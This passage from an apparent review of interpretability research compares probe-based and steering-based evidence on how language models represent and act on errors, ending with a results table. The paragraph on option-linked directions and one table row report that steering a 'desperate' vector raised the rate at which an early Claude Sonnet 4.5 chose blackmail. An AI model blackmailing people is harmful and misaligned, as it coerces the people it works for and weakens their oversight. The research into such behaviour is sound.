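The signal peaked late in all five models, but steering worked in only four of them. A late peak is a weak predictor because it was common everywhere, much as editing success in Hase and colleagues' study was close to its maximum at almost every layer. Late peaks were also just as common for correct signs in four of the models, so they show where models write signs rather than where they get them wrong.

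The last two columns show that the direction represents "minus" rather than "error". In the four steerable models, subtracting it changed a larger share of the correct minus signs than of the wrong ones. Subtracting it to fix errors would therefore do more harm than good on any set of problems where most minus signs are correct.

Another experiment comes closer to a test of mediation. Agarwal and colleagues averaged one layer's activations over correct solutions and copied the average into solutions that were about to go wrong, which repaired almost none of them. Copying in the other direction changed 79 of 107 correct signs in Mistral-Small. They explain that layers that always favour a minus have the same activations whether the sign is right or wrong. Those layers produce the sign, but whatever makes it wrong must act by another route, as with the name-copying head in the first section.

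It is less clear why Phi-4 resists steering, but the size of the lead is a better explanation than the one the paper suggests. Phi-4's median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, several times larger than in the other models, and about 15 layers contributed to it. When the researchers adjusted the dose to each case, about half of Phi-4's signs changed. The paper suggests that steering works better on layers that always push towards a minus than on layers that amplify a sign already chosen. But it classes Llama as a pure amplifier, and steering changed 81% of Llama's wrong minus signs on integrals, the highest rate of any model.

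### Correctness shared between models

Three other papers report that models represent information about their errors but make little use of it. The observational evidence in each is weaker than it first appears.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. Across all pairs of 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the probe was right 66% of the time. When they removed the subspace the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed. They call the shared information about correctness "epiphenomenal", meaning it does not influence the answers.

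Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe did only about 3 points better. Removing a subspace that predicts correctness this poorly would probably change little, even if the model used it. The 1.5% is also very imprecise, because it comes from only the five problems, out of 800, that all 14 models solved. That makes 70 answers, so 1.5% corresponds to about one changed answer.

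A second test used the 224 problems that at least 10 of the models had solved. Removing the subspace changed an average of 5.5% of answers in eight models (range 3.0% to 7.0%). Removing random subspaces of the same size would show whether this effect exceeds generic damage. Both tests used problems that most models find easy, where the correct answer probably has a large lead over the alternatives. Because both started from correct answers, neither could show whether the subspace contributes to wrong ones.

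### Following an error in written reasoning

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into one step of a model's written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B-IT sometimes ignored the error (silent bypass), sometimes corrected it openly, and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer (error propagation). A probe on the activations around the inserted error identified error propagation with 86.2% accuracy.

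The researchers steered at layer 21 with the direction from a linear version of this probe. None of 726 silent bypasses changed type, which puts the upper limit on the true rate of change at about 0.4%. Among cases that began as error propagation, the rate of error propagation also stayed near 100%. Steering with random directions gave the same results.

The probe may have detected task difficulty. Error propagation occurred in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems, so a probe that only recognised which dataset a question came from could predict error propagation fairly well. Jia and Mu checked a related probe, for silent bypass, against 198 human labels. It beat always guessing "bypass" by 21 points on general knowledge, matched it on GSM8K and did 6 points worse on hard reasoning.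 If a probe's accuracy comes mostly from task difficulty, there is little reason to expect its direction to control the behaviour.

A single direction may also be too narrow a target. When Jia and Mu steered with eight directions from a probe for all three behaviours, 14 of 57 cases of error propagation changed type (24.6%, with an interval from 15.1% to 37.1%). This was the best result among 66 combinations of settings, so it probably overstates the effect. But no single direction had changed more than 5% of cases, and chance is unlikely to produce a difference this large. Silent bypasses still hardly changed, at 8.3% or less in every combination.

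### An error detector that can't predict failures

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) describes a probe that detects a cause of failure instead of the failure itself. The researchers gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. They tested two Llama models and two Qwen models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. In every case, a linear probe distinguished corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Among the corrupted prompts, the same probe was close to chance at predicting which would lead to a wrong final answer.

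The two findings are compatible. Nearly all the corrupted prompts produce a strong reading, so the reading doesn't predict which ones the model recovers from. In the causal graph, the corruption X changes the quantity M, but among corrupted prompts M has almost no correlation with the failure Y. There is therefore no observed relationship between M and Y for an intervention that reduced M to confirm.

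Goel and colleagues used the probe to decide when to intervene, without editing the activations, and compared three interventions. Asking the model to check its work, or having it redo the previous step, made about as many correct answers wrong as it corrected. The third was to sample several continuations and keep the one with the lowest probe reading. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four answers and made none wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that a lower reading leads to better answers.

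### Whether causal features make better predictors

Researchers disagree about whether finding the components that cause a behaviour also helps to predict failures. One argument in favour is that a component the model uses should remain informative on new kinds of input, whereas an incidental correlation may disappear. Nguyen and colleagues' study allows a partial test. They trained a small classifier on the contributions of their circuit's components to predict whether a question was answerable. They compared it with one that used the same number of random components from outside the circuit, and with HaMI, an earlier method that reads whole activation vectors and involves no interventions.

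The average AUROC was 0.864 for the circuit, 0.757 for the random components and 0.838 for HaMI. The gap between the circuit and the random components may not come from causal selection, because the dials were trained on the answerability labels. Components chosen by their correlation with the same labels would be a fairer comparison than random ones.

HaMI used no causal selection but was nearly as accurate as the circuit. The circuit's average accuracy was 2.2 points higher on the original three datasets and, for the same ten models, 1.8 points higher on two datasets that neither method had trained on. These results support a small advantage for the circuit, but not the idea that causal features are especially robust to a change of data.

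Tiwari and colleagues' mask is evidence on the opposite question, whether observation can identify causal features. The mask identified them better than the gradient method, which measures the model's sensitivity directly but only to tiny changes. Neither study settles the dispute, but in both, observational methods worked well when they used the activations that occur on real inputs.

### What separates agreement from clash

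The studies differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate a cause. Comparisons within a study are more informative because most of the design stays the same.

The size of the edit doesn't explain the differences. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, removing the shared features changed twice as many answers as removing the aligned features, even though it took away only 5.7% of the residual stream's length, compared with 13.9% for the aligned features. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, random directions as large as the real one had almost no effect.

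The size of the lead that an edit has to overcome explains more. Adjusting the dose to the lead raised Phi-4's rate from 3% to about 50%, so a fixed dose can make a direction look inactive in a confident model. A preference test over 64 activities is much more sensitive, because each activity is compared with 63 others and some of those comparisons will be close.

The number of directions or layers matters in only some models. Using eight directions instead of one helped in Jia and Mu's study, but removing the contributions of Phi-4's 15 most important layers reduced its lead by only 1.34 of 17.8 logits.

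The two kinds of test also agreed more often when the direction represented one of the model's options. "Minus", "true" and "abstain" each favour a particular output. "Correct" doesn't, because pushing a model towards correctness along one direction can't specify which answer is right. Desperation is an exception, because it doesn't correspond to a particular output but still changed the rate of blackmail. Unlike a judgement of correctness, though, it makes some kinds of action more likely than others.

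The table lists the main results. The percentages can't be compared directly across rows because the studies used different doses and started from answers with different leads.

| Study | Models | Quantity and behaviour | Observed relationship | Effect of intervention | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Emotion vectors; preferences over 64 activities | r from −0.74 ("hostile") to 0.71 ("blissful") in the two examples | −303 and +212 Elo points; r = 0.85 with the observed correlations over 35 vectors | Unsteered activities |
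| Anthropic | Early Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Desperate" vector; blackmail | Rises as the model decides to blackmail | Raises the rate above 22% | "Calm" vector lowers it |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Truth direction; true-or-false answers | AUROC 0.98 | 18.1% of answers change | 0.7% for random features |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten, 3–14 billion parameters | Commit–abstain circuit; answering unanswerable questions | Margin's AUROC 0.811 | Amplification trades one error for the other | 20 random sets, for ablation |
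| Agarwal and colleagues | Five, 14–72 billion parameters | Minus direction; sign errors | 70–100% of errors peak late | 3–81% of wrong minus signs change | 1 of 923 for random directions |
| Usama and Chang | 14, and 8 in the second test | Correctness subspace; answers to solved problems | 66% accuracy, against 62.9% by guessing | 1.5% or 5.5% of answers change | Single attention heads |
| Jia and Mu | Gemma-2-9B | Error-propagation direction; following an inserted error | 86.2% accuracy | 0 of 726 bypasses change | Four random directions, same result |
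| Goel and colleagues | Five variants, 3–8 billion parameters | Corruption probe; wrong final answers | Above 0.98 for corruption, near chance for failure | Four answers rescued, none spoiled, in one model | Two other responses to the alarm |
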